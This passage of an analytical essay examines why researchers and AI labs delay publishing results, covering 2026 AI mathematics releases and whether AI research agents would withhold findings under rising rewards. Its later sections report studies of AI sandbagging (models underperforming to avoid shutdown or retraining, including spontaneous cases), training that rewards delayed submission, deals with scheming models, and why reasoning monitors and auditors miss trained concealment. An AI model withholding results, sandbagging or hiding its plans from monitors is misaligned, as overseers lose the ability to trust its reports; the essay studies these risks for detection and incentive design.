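### Delayed publication in the life sciences

The best-known figures come from a survey led by the Harvard health policy researcher Blumenthal (1997). The questionnaire went to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 64 percent replied. Of those who answered the question about delays, 410, or 19.8 percent, had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

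Some of the 410 researchers who delayed results wanted time to apply for a patent or to settle a dispute over who owned the work. Others were protecting a scientific lead. According to slides by Krimsky (2018), 28 percent of the 410 were delaying results they did not like.

These figures count respondents rather than papers. If a typical respondent finished ten papers in three years, and each of the 410 delayed only one, the delays affected about 2 percent of papers. Blumenthal also concluded that withholding was not widespread, but found it more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial scientists.

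That pattern fits the prediction that researchers with few close rivals risk little by waiting. But productive scientists also have more papers to delay. If every paper had a 2 percent chance of a long delay, someone with five papers would have a 10 percent chance of at least one, and someone with twenty would have a 33 percent chance. The link with business activity is easier to explain, since people who commercialise their research have more patents to apply for.

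Newer surveys mostly asked about a different kind of secrecy. In a survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists, described in Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind published findings had been refused at least once in three years. In a study published in 2006, 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of other life scientists admitted withholding data themselves, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. The questions also covered scientists who kept quiet about unpublished work in conversations and at conferences, as Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* explains, so the results aren't evidence that delayed publication had doubled since 1997.

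People may also under-report their own secrecy. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, found that 23.0 percent had been refused something connected with published research, but only 7.9 percent had refused such a request themselves. One person can refuse many requests, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. All these surveys are nearly twenty years old or older, so they are a weak guide to how scientists publish today.

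Different reasons for delay need different remedies. A scientist may withhold a result to protect a lead and win the next result too, which can be worthwhile even when every reward is fixed. An inventor who is waiting to file a patent application no longer has that reason to wait after filing. Someone who would rather nobody saw a result may never find a good time to publish it, and a sponsor cannot fix that by slowing the growth of a reward.

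### More than a hundred unpublished proofs

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September, it had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. These were in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, for which OpenAI had already published a solution. The company announced the other results but gave no details.

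The evidence that OpenAI was holding finished results is unusually good because the company said so itself. Its explanation was that the speed of progress had surprised its mathematicians, who were discussing how best to tell their field. OpenAI was also responding to a protest by mathematicians that month, and Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces the advisory group to that response. OpenAI had approached some of the group's future members about an external board, but they chose to set up an independent one. AGMAI's nine members are unpaid, and their immediate task, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, is to advise OpenAI on how to release the results.

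AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September, its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommended that laboratories release significant results "as soon as possible". Laboratories should first look for earlier work that used the same ideas, and rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. They should also have a computer check as much of the proofs as possible, but if that would take too long, they should publish anyway and state how much the computer had checked. The group would have preferred laboratories not to test advanced problems on private models at all.

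OpenAI released its results on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice and wanted to enable further progress in mathematics.

According to OpenAI's dates, training began 39 days before the release, so none of the model's proofs could be older than that. More than 100 of the results existed 15 days before the release. If OpenAI included those results, as seems likely, it held them for between 15 and 39 days. The papers linked in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) are dated from 23 September to 5 October, but those may be the dates of the write-ups. AGMAI's list of what a laboratory should publish with each proof includes the prompts, the time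 taken and the estimated cost, but not the date of discovery, which an outsider would need to work out how long a result was held.

### Was the time well spent?

A few weeks of checking and rewriting can be worthwhile, but the October papers were still hard to read. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, thought the paper proving the Unique Games Conjecture was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and she had worked on it for as long as he had known her.

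Outsiders quickly improved some of the proofs once they could see them. One of OpenAI's results in number theory rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers. Within weeks, mathematicians were posting simpler proofs, often with AI assistance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes one that is only three pages long. So OpenAI had little reason to keep proofs secret while it polished them, and the secrecy delayed this outside work.

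During the two weeks between the announcement and the release, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 problems, but not which ones. Anyone working on a well-known problem had to guess whether to continue.

The delay in announcing another AI-generated proof is easier to defend, because holding a result until people can understand it isn't withholding. Aaronson writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that a team at an organisation called PSI told him about its proof several weeks before the announcement and asked him to keep it secret. The proof settled a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts did not believe in. By the time he wrote about the secrecy, human experts had understood the proof and other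 researchers had written a readable account of it.

### News of rivals

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumour and the new model's abilities led the company to try the model on all the prize problems still open. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They found a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a computer check took another 17 hours.

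The rumour concerned two rivals, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. Contrary to the rumour, they had solved a version of a related problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof and contacting them to offer a joint announcement.

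Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates the pair's breakthrough to 15 August and says they published their paper hastily. They had wanted more time to make an AI-generated proof readable, but published in early September after learning of OpenAI's work. OpenAI published on 8 September, two days after its computer check. News of rival work therefore led OpenAI to begin its search sooner and the pair to publish sooner.

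The two-day delay for Navier–Stokes was much shorter than the delays of 15 days or more for the later results. Competition is one likely reason, but one paper is also easier to prepare than hundreds, and OpenAI had not yet asked outside mathematicians for advice.

The dispute that followed raised a different concern about secrecy. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools for their unpublished work, and *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) discusses whether researchers can safely do so. OpenAI denied the allegations about its proof's origins, according to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026). The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from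 the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule this out. If such data can improve a company's models, a holder who uses a competitor's AI system may increase λ, the rival-report rate, without telling anyone about the result.

A second close finish came in November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both proofs show that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a function of an n × n table of numbers, must be very large. Leaving out constants in the exponent, Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)), so OpenAI's is somewhat weaker.

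OpenAI may have had a finished proof and released it once Anthropic's publication removed the reason to wait. But it may have been about to publish anyway, or its model may have found the proof that day. OpenAI's October results took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of its public products. When a laboratory can solve hard problems this fast, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it withheld a result, postponed the search, or began searching only when its rival published.

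### Results kept back for security

Some results are dangerous to publish. For example, a published method for breaking widely used encryption would let criminals and spies read private data before anyone could replace the affected systems.

In late November 2026, Aaronson said he was virtually certain that AI laboratories held important unpublished results in cryptography, citing several reliable but unnamed sources. Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed the claim. It was a rumour, but Aaronson is a well-connected expert who used to work at OpenAI.

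On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical approach to problems that underlie quantum-resistant cryptography. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news listing, cites a report by The Information that a new Cryptography Incident Review Group had discussed Anthropic's results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT earlier that month. So Anthropic had shared some results privately before it announced them.

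The listing also includes, and labels as a rumour, a Washington Post report that technology firms were upgrading their encryption faster after the US National Security Agency warned about an unpublished AI discovery. Nobody has established that the agency's warnings, Aaronson's remark and Anthropic's announcement all concern the same result.

If these reports are right, the delay may have protected the public, much as it does when someone who finds a software flaw gives the company time to repair it before publishing the details. But replacing an encryption method can take far longer than repairing one program, and secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of making it each week, the secret has a 54 percent chance of lasting through a 12-week repair but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting two years. Rival laboratories have published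 proofs of the same theorem on the same day, so a result that one laboratory withholds may not stay secret for long.

A laboratory with other reasons to wait can also use security as a convenient excuse. It helps to check whether the laboratory has warned the people who can repair the affected systems, since a delay doesn't protect the public if those people don't know about the problem. A laboratory that is waiting for a better price has no need to tell anyone.

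### Delay without a rising reward

There is no sign that a rising payment caused these delays. The prize for Navier–Stokes had been $1 million since 2000, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money. In Li's contract model, a rising bonus can be enough to make a researcher hide a success, but OpenAI held back more than 100 proofs without a rising bonus.

OpenAI may have had another selfish reason to wait, since a large batch of proofs may attract more attention than the same proofs published one at a time. AGMAI warned laboratories against using mathematical results as marketing. There is no evidence that OpenAI waited for this reason, and the pressure to publish before a rival was a reason not to wait.

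People also made the decisions in every case. OpenAI's agents found the proofs, but the company decided when to publish them, so the episode is evidence about firms that run AI agents, not about what an agent would do if it controlled its own reports. For such firms, the October release gives a rough idea of how long an ordinary delay lasts. A sponsor who learned that a firm had held a proof for three weeks would have little reason to suspect it was waiting for a larger bounty. Checking and rewriting would much less convincingly explain a delay of 37.6 weeks, which the timing rule recommends in the original bounty example.

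## What a rising reward would do to an AI research agent

Suppose an AI research agent, rather than the firm that runs it, decides when to submit a result, and the reward is still growing. The agent's reasons for waiting depend on who gets the reward.

### Who receives the reward

At present, the firm that operates an AI agent usually collects the money. Economic models often treat the agent as a worker who earns the user's payment and bears the cost of computing, though *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) separates the two by modeling a client who pays a firm for performance and a firm that operates several AI models of different quality and cost. For a bounty, r and λ then depend on the firm and its competitors, as they would for any other company. The agent may hand over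 its solution within minutes, and the firm then decides whether to withhold it. The agent takes part in the withholding only if the firm tells it to, for example by having it write a misleading progress report.

A developer can also use the reward to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training method makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses a discount factor, which plays the role of r but applies per step of the task instead of per week. λ is zero unless the developer builds rivals into the exercise. An agent that learned to submit late might keep doing so after training, even when it gains nothing by waiting and rivals are so quick that a holder who calculated the best time to submit would hurry.

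Finally, someone could promise the model a reward of its own. Such proposals mostly concern confessions rather than research results. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers if they admit it and cooperate. A system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option. In *Making deals with AIs* (2025), Finlinson and West planned a tournament with a bounty to try out simple deals with existing models.

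A confession resembles a finished result, because the model may be the only one who knows there is something to report. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* recommends paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, which is sensible because a bare admission would not convince sceptics. But if the company keeps improving its offer because no model has confessed, a model can get more by staying silent longer.

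A model waiting for its own reward has to account for the chance that it will be retired before it can collect. Suppose the sponsor of the weekly bounty promises the money to the model, and each week there is a 2 percent chance that the developer retires the model. That raises k from 2.1 to 4.1 percent a week and cuts the planned wait from 37.6 weeks to 14.4. If the model instead knows that it will be retired in week 20, and not before, it should report just before that date.

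Distrust of the sponsor gives an AI agent a reason to hurry only if the promise seems to become less reliable over time. If the agent sees a 50 percent chance of the sponsor breaking its promise, whatever the date, the expected reward is halved at every date and the agent waits just as long. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would also suit a sponsor who wants prompt reports. *Being honest with AIs* discusses policies that would make developers' promises more credible. Like the payment guarantees that Ozment recommends for testers, these policies would make it safer both to accept a deal and to delay reporting.

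It is unclear whether current models want anything that a sponsor could give them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal in the usual sense requires somebody who wants something. A model may still behave patiently or impatiently without having desires. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an agent's discount factor as a feature of its behaviour that the operator can influence through the agent's memory, length of service and role description. An agent that works on one problem for months needs a long memory, so the changes that make it useful for research may also make it more willing to wait for the reward to rise.

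### How training can reward waiting

Consider a practice task with 100 steps, in which the agent has a solution from the start. Submitting it at step t earns

1 + 0.05t.

With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay makes a reward worth 1 percent less. The best policy therefore has the highest value of

(1 + 0.05t) · 0.99ᵗ.

Submitting at step 79 earns the agent 4.95. Submitting one step later earns 5, which is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 at step 79, so the two options are equal. Waiting another step is always better before step 79 and always worse after it. The agent therefore does best to submit at about step 79, after withholding the solution for almost four-fifths of the task. At the start of the task, this policy is worth 2.24, compared with 1 for submitting immediately. Without discounting, the agent waits until the last step and earns 6.

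This is the same timing rule that Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive in *Why wait?* for decisions in economics, biology and machine learning. They find that the best time to collect a reward that grows linearly from zero is one divided by the discount rate, which would be about step 99 here. The starting reward of 1 is worth 20 steps of growth, so the best time is 20 steps earlier.

An agent can learn to delay submitting a finished result without intending to deceive anyone or knowing that the reward is growing. A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average. Suppose four attempts all reach a solution at step 20, but the agent submits at steps 20, 30, 50 and 80, perhaps because it rechecks its work for longer in some attempts. The rewards are 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 5, and the average is 3.25. Training therefore makes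 the two longest delays more common and the two shortest ones rarer.

Training can also encourage postponed search or slow work. If the model always submits as soon as it solves the problem, but takes 10 steps in one attempt and 40 in another, the slower attempt gets twice the reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration Hacking* that GRPO gets no signal from the reward if every attempt is identical. A model that always finished and submitted at the same step would therefore never discover that delay raises the reward, but attempts at real research problems vary far too much for a developer to count on this.

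A discount factor of about 0.952 or lower would remove the incentive to withhold results by making immediate submission the best policy. But a reward 100 steps away would then be worth less than 1 percent of its full value, so the model would have little reason to learn anything that takes that long. Ending practice tasks at random would have the same effect, since Tannira and Bettencourt note that a discount factor can also represent a risk at each step. The chance of ending would have to be almost 5 percent per step, so fewer than one in a hundred tasks of that length would reach their end. Developers need a patient agent to complete long projects, but a patient agent gains more by withholding.

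No sensible developer would choose this reward formula, but a firm could create a similar one by accident if it trained its agents on the bounty money they earn and some of those bounties grew over time. The agents' income would rise during training, and the firm might not notice that some of the increase came from agents submitting results later.

### How language models choose between now and later

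No published experiment appears to have given a language model a finished result and a reward that grows until the model reports that result. Existing tests cover parts of the problem, such as patience, risk and bidding.

The closest study adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one treat now or get two by waiting. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran 19,200 trials with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each simulated minute, an agent could take the marshmallow for 1 point or keep waiting. If it lasted until the final minute, it received 2 points. The agent waited to the end in 75.9 percent of the trials and ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity in 12.5 percent.

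The agents' patience depended heavily on the characters the prompt told them to play. The odds of giving in during any given minute were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed the instructions about age and craving, almost every agent waited. Agents were more likely to give in when they were told to question themselves at every step or when they saw what other agents chose.

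This shows that the model can wait for a larger reward, but it is weak evidence about whether it would withhold research. The reward rises only once, no rival can take it, and waiting always earns more points. The original experiment also probably appears many times in the model's training data. A rising bounty would present a harder decision, because the agent would have to weigh next week's increase against the chance of losing the whole bounty.

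Questionnaires give a rough idea of how models discount money. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire with choices between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. On the scale psychologists use for this questionnaire, $100 promised in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and at least $87 to the models.

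This difference greatly changes how long a holder would wait to claim the original weekly bounty. If there are no rivals and the holder reconsiders every week, the fitted curve has a typical person reporting after about one week, when the weekly growth falls to 9.1 percent of the reward. A holder with the models' rates would wait 23 to 78 weeks, until the growth falls to between 3.0 and 1.1 percent. These waiting times are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the models' preferences were unstable across contexts, and because the choices involved imaginary money.

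The way an agent discounts delayed rewards may also affect when it reports a result. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to 60 months later. The answers fit a hyperbolic curve, in which each extra month of delay matters less the further away it is. People show a similar pattern. An agent that discounts this way may plan on the first day to wait years while the weekly bounty grows, but report much sooner, once the reward is large and another week's growth adds little to it.

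An agent that withholds results strategically also has to understand deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and sometimes added a deadline that only the first option could meet. When the deadline ruled out the later payment, a small Qwen model still chose it about half the time. Only leading commercial models, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases. Less capable models would therefore be unreliable at strategic withholding, because they might wait until after the programme ends.

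Models that write out their reasoning before answering may respond more strongly to a growing reward. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent and brought them closer to the option with the highest average payoff. But mood still affected those choices. When the prompt told a model to feel even mild fear, it never gambled. An agent given such a prompt might report its solution at once rather than gamble on a larger reward, so a sponsor could see very different delays from the same model under two prompts.

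In a stopping game, a player who continues risks losing the reward. *CogBench* (2024) and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) give models a task in which each pump of a balloon adds money, but the balloon may burst and wipe out all the earnings. This is close to the bounty problem, with the burst in place of a rival's report. However, the player has to pump to earn more, while the holder of a finished proof only has to wait. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to end the game early in a war of attrition, where both players lose more the longer they hold out. That result is weak evidence of how a holder would act when waiting brings no such losses.

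Auctions are more relevant, since a rising bounty is a kind of auction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested five models in seven settings. Three of the models strayed further from theory in first-price auctions, where the best bid depends on what rivals will do, than in second-price auctions, where it does not. They did better when the price rose in steps and they only had to decide when to drop out. A rising bounty also rises in steps, but the holder of a finished result has to guess what rivals will do, as in a first-price auction. Models may therefore choose a date that is far too early or far too late.

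The same work contains the clearest hint of strategic timing. In a simulated online marketplace, the amount of last-minute bidding by GPT-4o depended on the rule for closing the auction, and the rules ranked in the same order as they do for people. So at least one model adjusted its timing to the rules without special training for the task.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give an agent a correct, checked solution at the first step, raise the announced reward at different speeds, and record when the agent submits. They would also need trials with a flat reward, because an agent may delay to check its work. The extra delay under a rising reward would measure withholding.

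### When a low score pays

Much more evidence exists on sandbagging, which shows whether models will hide something they can do when success has bad consequences.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows that underperforming can be an agent's best policy. In the paper's model, an agent takes a series of tests of dangerous abilities and values high scores for their own sake. If its total score reaches a safety limit, the developer shuts it down or retrains it, and the agent loses its gains. Otherwise, the developer releases the agent, which can then do what it likes for a further period.

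The simulations use 50 tests and five actions, with average scores from 2.4 to 78.4. An agent that always chose its best action would usually cross a limit of 200 within a few tests. The optimal agent instead switches early to the lowest-scoring action. With a limit of 1,000, it chooses its best action for about five to ten tests and then holds back. The incentive to hold back is strong even when the period after release lasts only 100 steps. That period is worth 7,840 points, so raising the chance of surviving until then by one percentage point is worth about 78 points, as much as the best action earns in one test.

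The agent gives up a reward now for a larger one later, just as a holder does when it withholds a solution. But the agent has to perform badly to reach the later reward, while the holder only has to stay silent. The paper proves what an ideal agent would do under these rules, but the proof does not establish whether language models behave this way.

### Instructed, trained and spontaneous sandbagging

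Experiments on sandbagging in language models began with van der Weij and others (2024), who showed that leading models could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on other tests. Since then, researchers have instructed models to sandbag, trained them to do it, and looked for models that do it without being instructed or trained to. These three kinds of experiment provide very different evidence about what an agent would do with a rising reward.

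*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested instructed sandbagging in Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. The model answered ordinary data-analysis questions, each preceded by a note presenting it as part of a dangerous-capability test. A system prompt gave the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and warned that a high score on such a test would lead the developer to modify it. The prompt also told the model to score low enough to avoid this and not to reveal what it was doing.

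The researchers counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong, another AI model classified the error as deliberate, and Kimi had answered the same question correctly without the note. By this measure, Kimi sandbagged on 43 percent of the questions. The team then trained Kimi on fictional documents that described the test and its penalties as real, and the figure rose to 96 percent. Kimi never sandbagged without the note, before or after the training.

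The extra training made the threat more believable to Kimi but did not give it a new goal. Before the training, the model doubted the note in about half of the trials, and when it did, it usually answered honestly. With six other versions of the story, sandbagging rose from 47 to 86 percent, so the effect did not depend on one exact wording. A rising reward might work the same way. An agent that suspects a test, or doubts that the reward will grow, has little reason to wait. A sponsor with a public and reliable payment record removes that doubt.

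The result also shows that an operator could easily get an agent to withhold its findings. Kimi hid its ability because it was instructed to, and holding back a report is simpler than choosing wrong answers. The experiment cannot show whether Kimi would have hidden its ability without those instructions.

Training can make the behaviour harder to undo. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to write faulty code when a task appeared to be part of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65 percent of coding tests normally, but only about 20 percent when the task appeared to be an evaluation. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code did not restore the ability in the most thoroughly trained version. By contrast, on another set of programming tasks, a model that had only been instructed to underperform recovered within 100 training steps. Similarly, if training has taught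 an agent to submit late, a sponsor's request for prompt reports may not be enough to undo the habit.

The evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is mixed. Jang and colleagues gave 12 leading models a neutral prompt and let them find files that described their training and, in some versions, how their accuracy would affect what happened to them. The models deliberately underperformed to influence their training in 23.3 percent of trials when the files gave the most information, and still did so in 17.9 percent (43 of 240) when they gave the least.

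The paper nevertheless concludes that current leading models do not behave this way spontaneously. That seems too reassuring, because nobody told the models in those 43 trials to underperform, although the files did tell them that they were in training. The paper's view is supported by how rare the behaviour was when the researchers put the least information directly in the prompt, and by the many models that discussed underperforming without doing it. Another AI model classified the trials, and it may have made mistakes.

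Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models in situations where misbehaving could avert a threat, such as retirement. They found no model that reliably behaved well only because it suspected someone was watching. But *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models deliberately underperformed without being explicitly told to. Spontaneous sandbagging therefore seems possible but uncommon, and it depends heavily on what the model has learned about its situation.

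In all of these experiments, the model faces a loss, such as shutdown or retraining, whereas a rising reward offers a gain. Withholding a result may also conflict less directly with a model's honesty training than giving a deliberately wrong answer does. These differences could make withholding more common than sandbagging. But models learn to finish tasks and hand in their answers, which makes them less likely to wait.

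### Recovering a hidden ability

Identifying sandbagging models has proved harder than getting them to stop. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team had 160 working hours to work out which ones, and classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing.

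Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But this training failed as a way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes improved honest models too. Jang and colleagues also recovered hidden abilities by training on good examples, in one case within ten training steps. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to correct than a model that hides its ability in pursuit of its own goal.

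This remedy does little for an unsolved research problem, since nobody has a correct answer to train on. Training on other problems may not be enough. In the auditing contest, training a model on examples from tasks where it was not sandbagging failed to restore its ability on the tasks where it was. Even a full recovery would show only that the agent can solve the problem now, not that it had already solved it in week 1.

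However, a recovery test could be good evidence of postponed search. An auditor can rerun the version of the model the agent used months ago to see whether it could have solved the problem then, which is impossible with a human researcher. If the old version solves the problem in a few hours, its operator has to explain why the search began so late. The auditor needs the operator's cooperation to run the test, and has to keep the published solution away from the model.

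Other methods alter the model's internals. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the activity inside four open-weight models when they answered honestly and when they followed instructions to underperform. Switching off a small share of the components whose connections had changed most restored part of the lost accuracy. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Jang and colleagues got a similar, temporary improvement by adding small random changes to a model trained to underperform. Both methods require access that a sponsor does not normally have.

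An outsider has to look for patterns in the answers. Psychologists can detect some people who fake a poor memory by checking whether they score worse than chance on multiple-choice tests, which is only possible if they know the right answers and avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models told to underperform, but the models mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that one model chose the fifth or sixth option in 58 percent of its answers. Such a pattern can expose a clumsy sandbagger, but a more sophisticated one might not show it, according to the paper.

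Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores, and try it on simulated agents. A sponsor could run a similar test on submission dates. If the reward grows linearly, a holder's target price is the same no matter when it finds the solution. The sponsor therefore has reason to suspect withholding if one operator's results on easy and hard problems keep arriving when the reward is roughly the same. The pattern would be weaker if λ differed greatly between the problems, and a handful of results would not be enough to prove withholding.

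### What an agent's written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an operator might check it for a plan to wait. This would have worked very well in some experiments. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke sandbagging and found that, in their reasoning, the models stated 99.3 percent of their decisions to sandbag, and that these decisions caused the wrong answers. Programs that read the reasoning also reliably caught the models that Jang and colleagues had trained to underperform.

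Those conditions are favourable, however, because a model whose prompt gives it a reason to underperform has to work out what to do, and it does so in writing. For their contest, Taylor and colleagues trained the behaviour directly into the models, so the reasoning contained no plan for an auditor to find. Haroen and colleagues saw something similar in a model that other researchers had trained to seek rewards. After they taught it in which situations nobody would check its honesty, it misled customers in 33 percent of unmonitored trials, up from 9 percent, but its reasoning rarely mentioned what it had learned.

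Written reasoning can also make a model look worse than it is. In coding tasks, *In-Context Environments* found that models stated an intention to sandbag and then produced correct code. If a research agent writes that the reward will be higher next week but submits its result anyway, it has not withheld the result.

A delay learned in training would be the hardest to spot. The agent in the 100-step example doesn't have to write that it is waiting for a larger reward. It might write that it wants to check the proof once more, then keep checking for another 50 steps, because attempts with more checking received higher rewards in training. For a mathematical proof or a faster algorithm, the operator can compare when the solution first passed an automatic check with when the agent submitted it. If the later checks found no errors and changed nothing, those dates are better evidence of withholding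 than the agent's explanation.

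## Reward schemes that do not pay for delay

Catching an agent that waits is hard, so a sponsor may do better to choose a reward that removes the gain from waiting. Suppose an AI agent could solve the problem in the original bounty at a cost of $5,000. The reward starts at $10,000 and grows by $1,000 a week. The discount rate plus the rival-report rate, k, is 2.1 percent a week. Unless a rival reports first, the agent starts work in week 42.6 and claims about $52,600.

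If the sponsor caps the reward at $30,000, the agent claims it in week 20, whereas a flat reward of $30,000 would have bought the same result on the first day. The rising reward looks much better if k is 10.1 percent, because the agent then claims about $14,900 in week 4.9. The averages in this table account for rivals who report first.

| Reward | Agent's plan | Sponsor's average wait | Average payment |
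|---|---|---|---|
| Rising without a cap, k = 2.1% | $52,600 in week 42.6 | 28.7 weeks | $38,700 |
| Rising to $30,000, k = 2.1% | $30,000 in week 20 | 16.5 weeks | $26,500 |
| Rising to $30,000, k = 10.1% | $14,900 in week 4.9 | 3.9 weeks | $13,900 |
| Flat $30,000 | $30,000 on the first day | none | $30,000 |

Suppose the sponsor loses $2,000 for each week without the result. When rivals are slow, the capped rising reward saves about $3,500 compared with the flat one, but the delay costs $33,000. When rivals are quick, it saves about $16,100 and the delay costs only $7,700.

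With slow rivals, the sponsor can't even infer the agent's costs from its claim under the capped reward. An agent that needed $25,000 to solve the problem would claim $30,000 in week 20, just as the agent that needed $5,000 would.

A good alternative should remove the gain from waiting, still attract people and agents to hard problems, cost the sponsor little, and depend only on things the sponsor can observe. None of the schemes below does well on all four criteria.

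### Flat rewards

A flat reward gives nobody a reason to withhold a result or postpone a search. Google relied on this reasoning when it replaced its yearly Pwnium contest with constant rewards. Li finds that a bonus that never rises is best when only the researcher sees a success and nobody discounts the future. Even Ozment's bug auction would let a company keep the reward constant once its product is on sale.

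The main problem is choosing the amount. If the sponsor offers $30,000 for work that costs $40,000, nobody starts. The sponsor may then raise the offer, and agents who expect this have a reason to wait again.

Offering a high amount from the start can be expensive. Google's July 2024 increase, which Wang and colleagues studied, is a rough guide to the cost. Each additional flaw cost Google about seven and a half times the old average payment, because it also paid the higher rates for flaws it would have received anyway.

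The increase was much better value for Tier 0, Google's most sensitive systems. Google received reports of 6 flaws in these systems in the 18 months before the change, or 2 per six months, and 20 in the six months after it. The average payment rose from about $7,400 to $16,600, so each extra flaw cost about $17,600, or 2.4 times the old average. These numbers are small, but they are some evidence that a sponsor should offer high flat rewards only for a few hard and important problems.

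### Falling rewards

If a reward falls over time, anyone who delays reporting a result earns less. The blockchain project Cosmos used a simple version of this scheme, paying 1.5 times its normal rate for flaws in its development kit until its main network launched. A critical flaw earned at least $3,750 before the launch, which implies a minimum of $2,500 afterwards.

The US military research agency DARPA tried a falling reward on AI systems. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched for software flaws and repaired them for about 143 hours without human help. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the organisers multiplied the points for each submission by

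0.5 + (time remaining)/(2 × total time).

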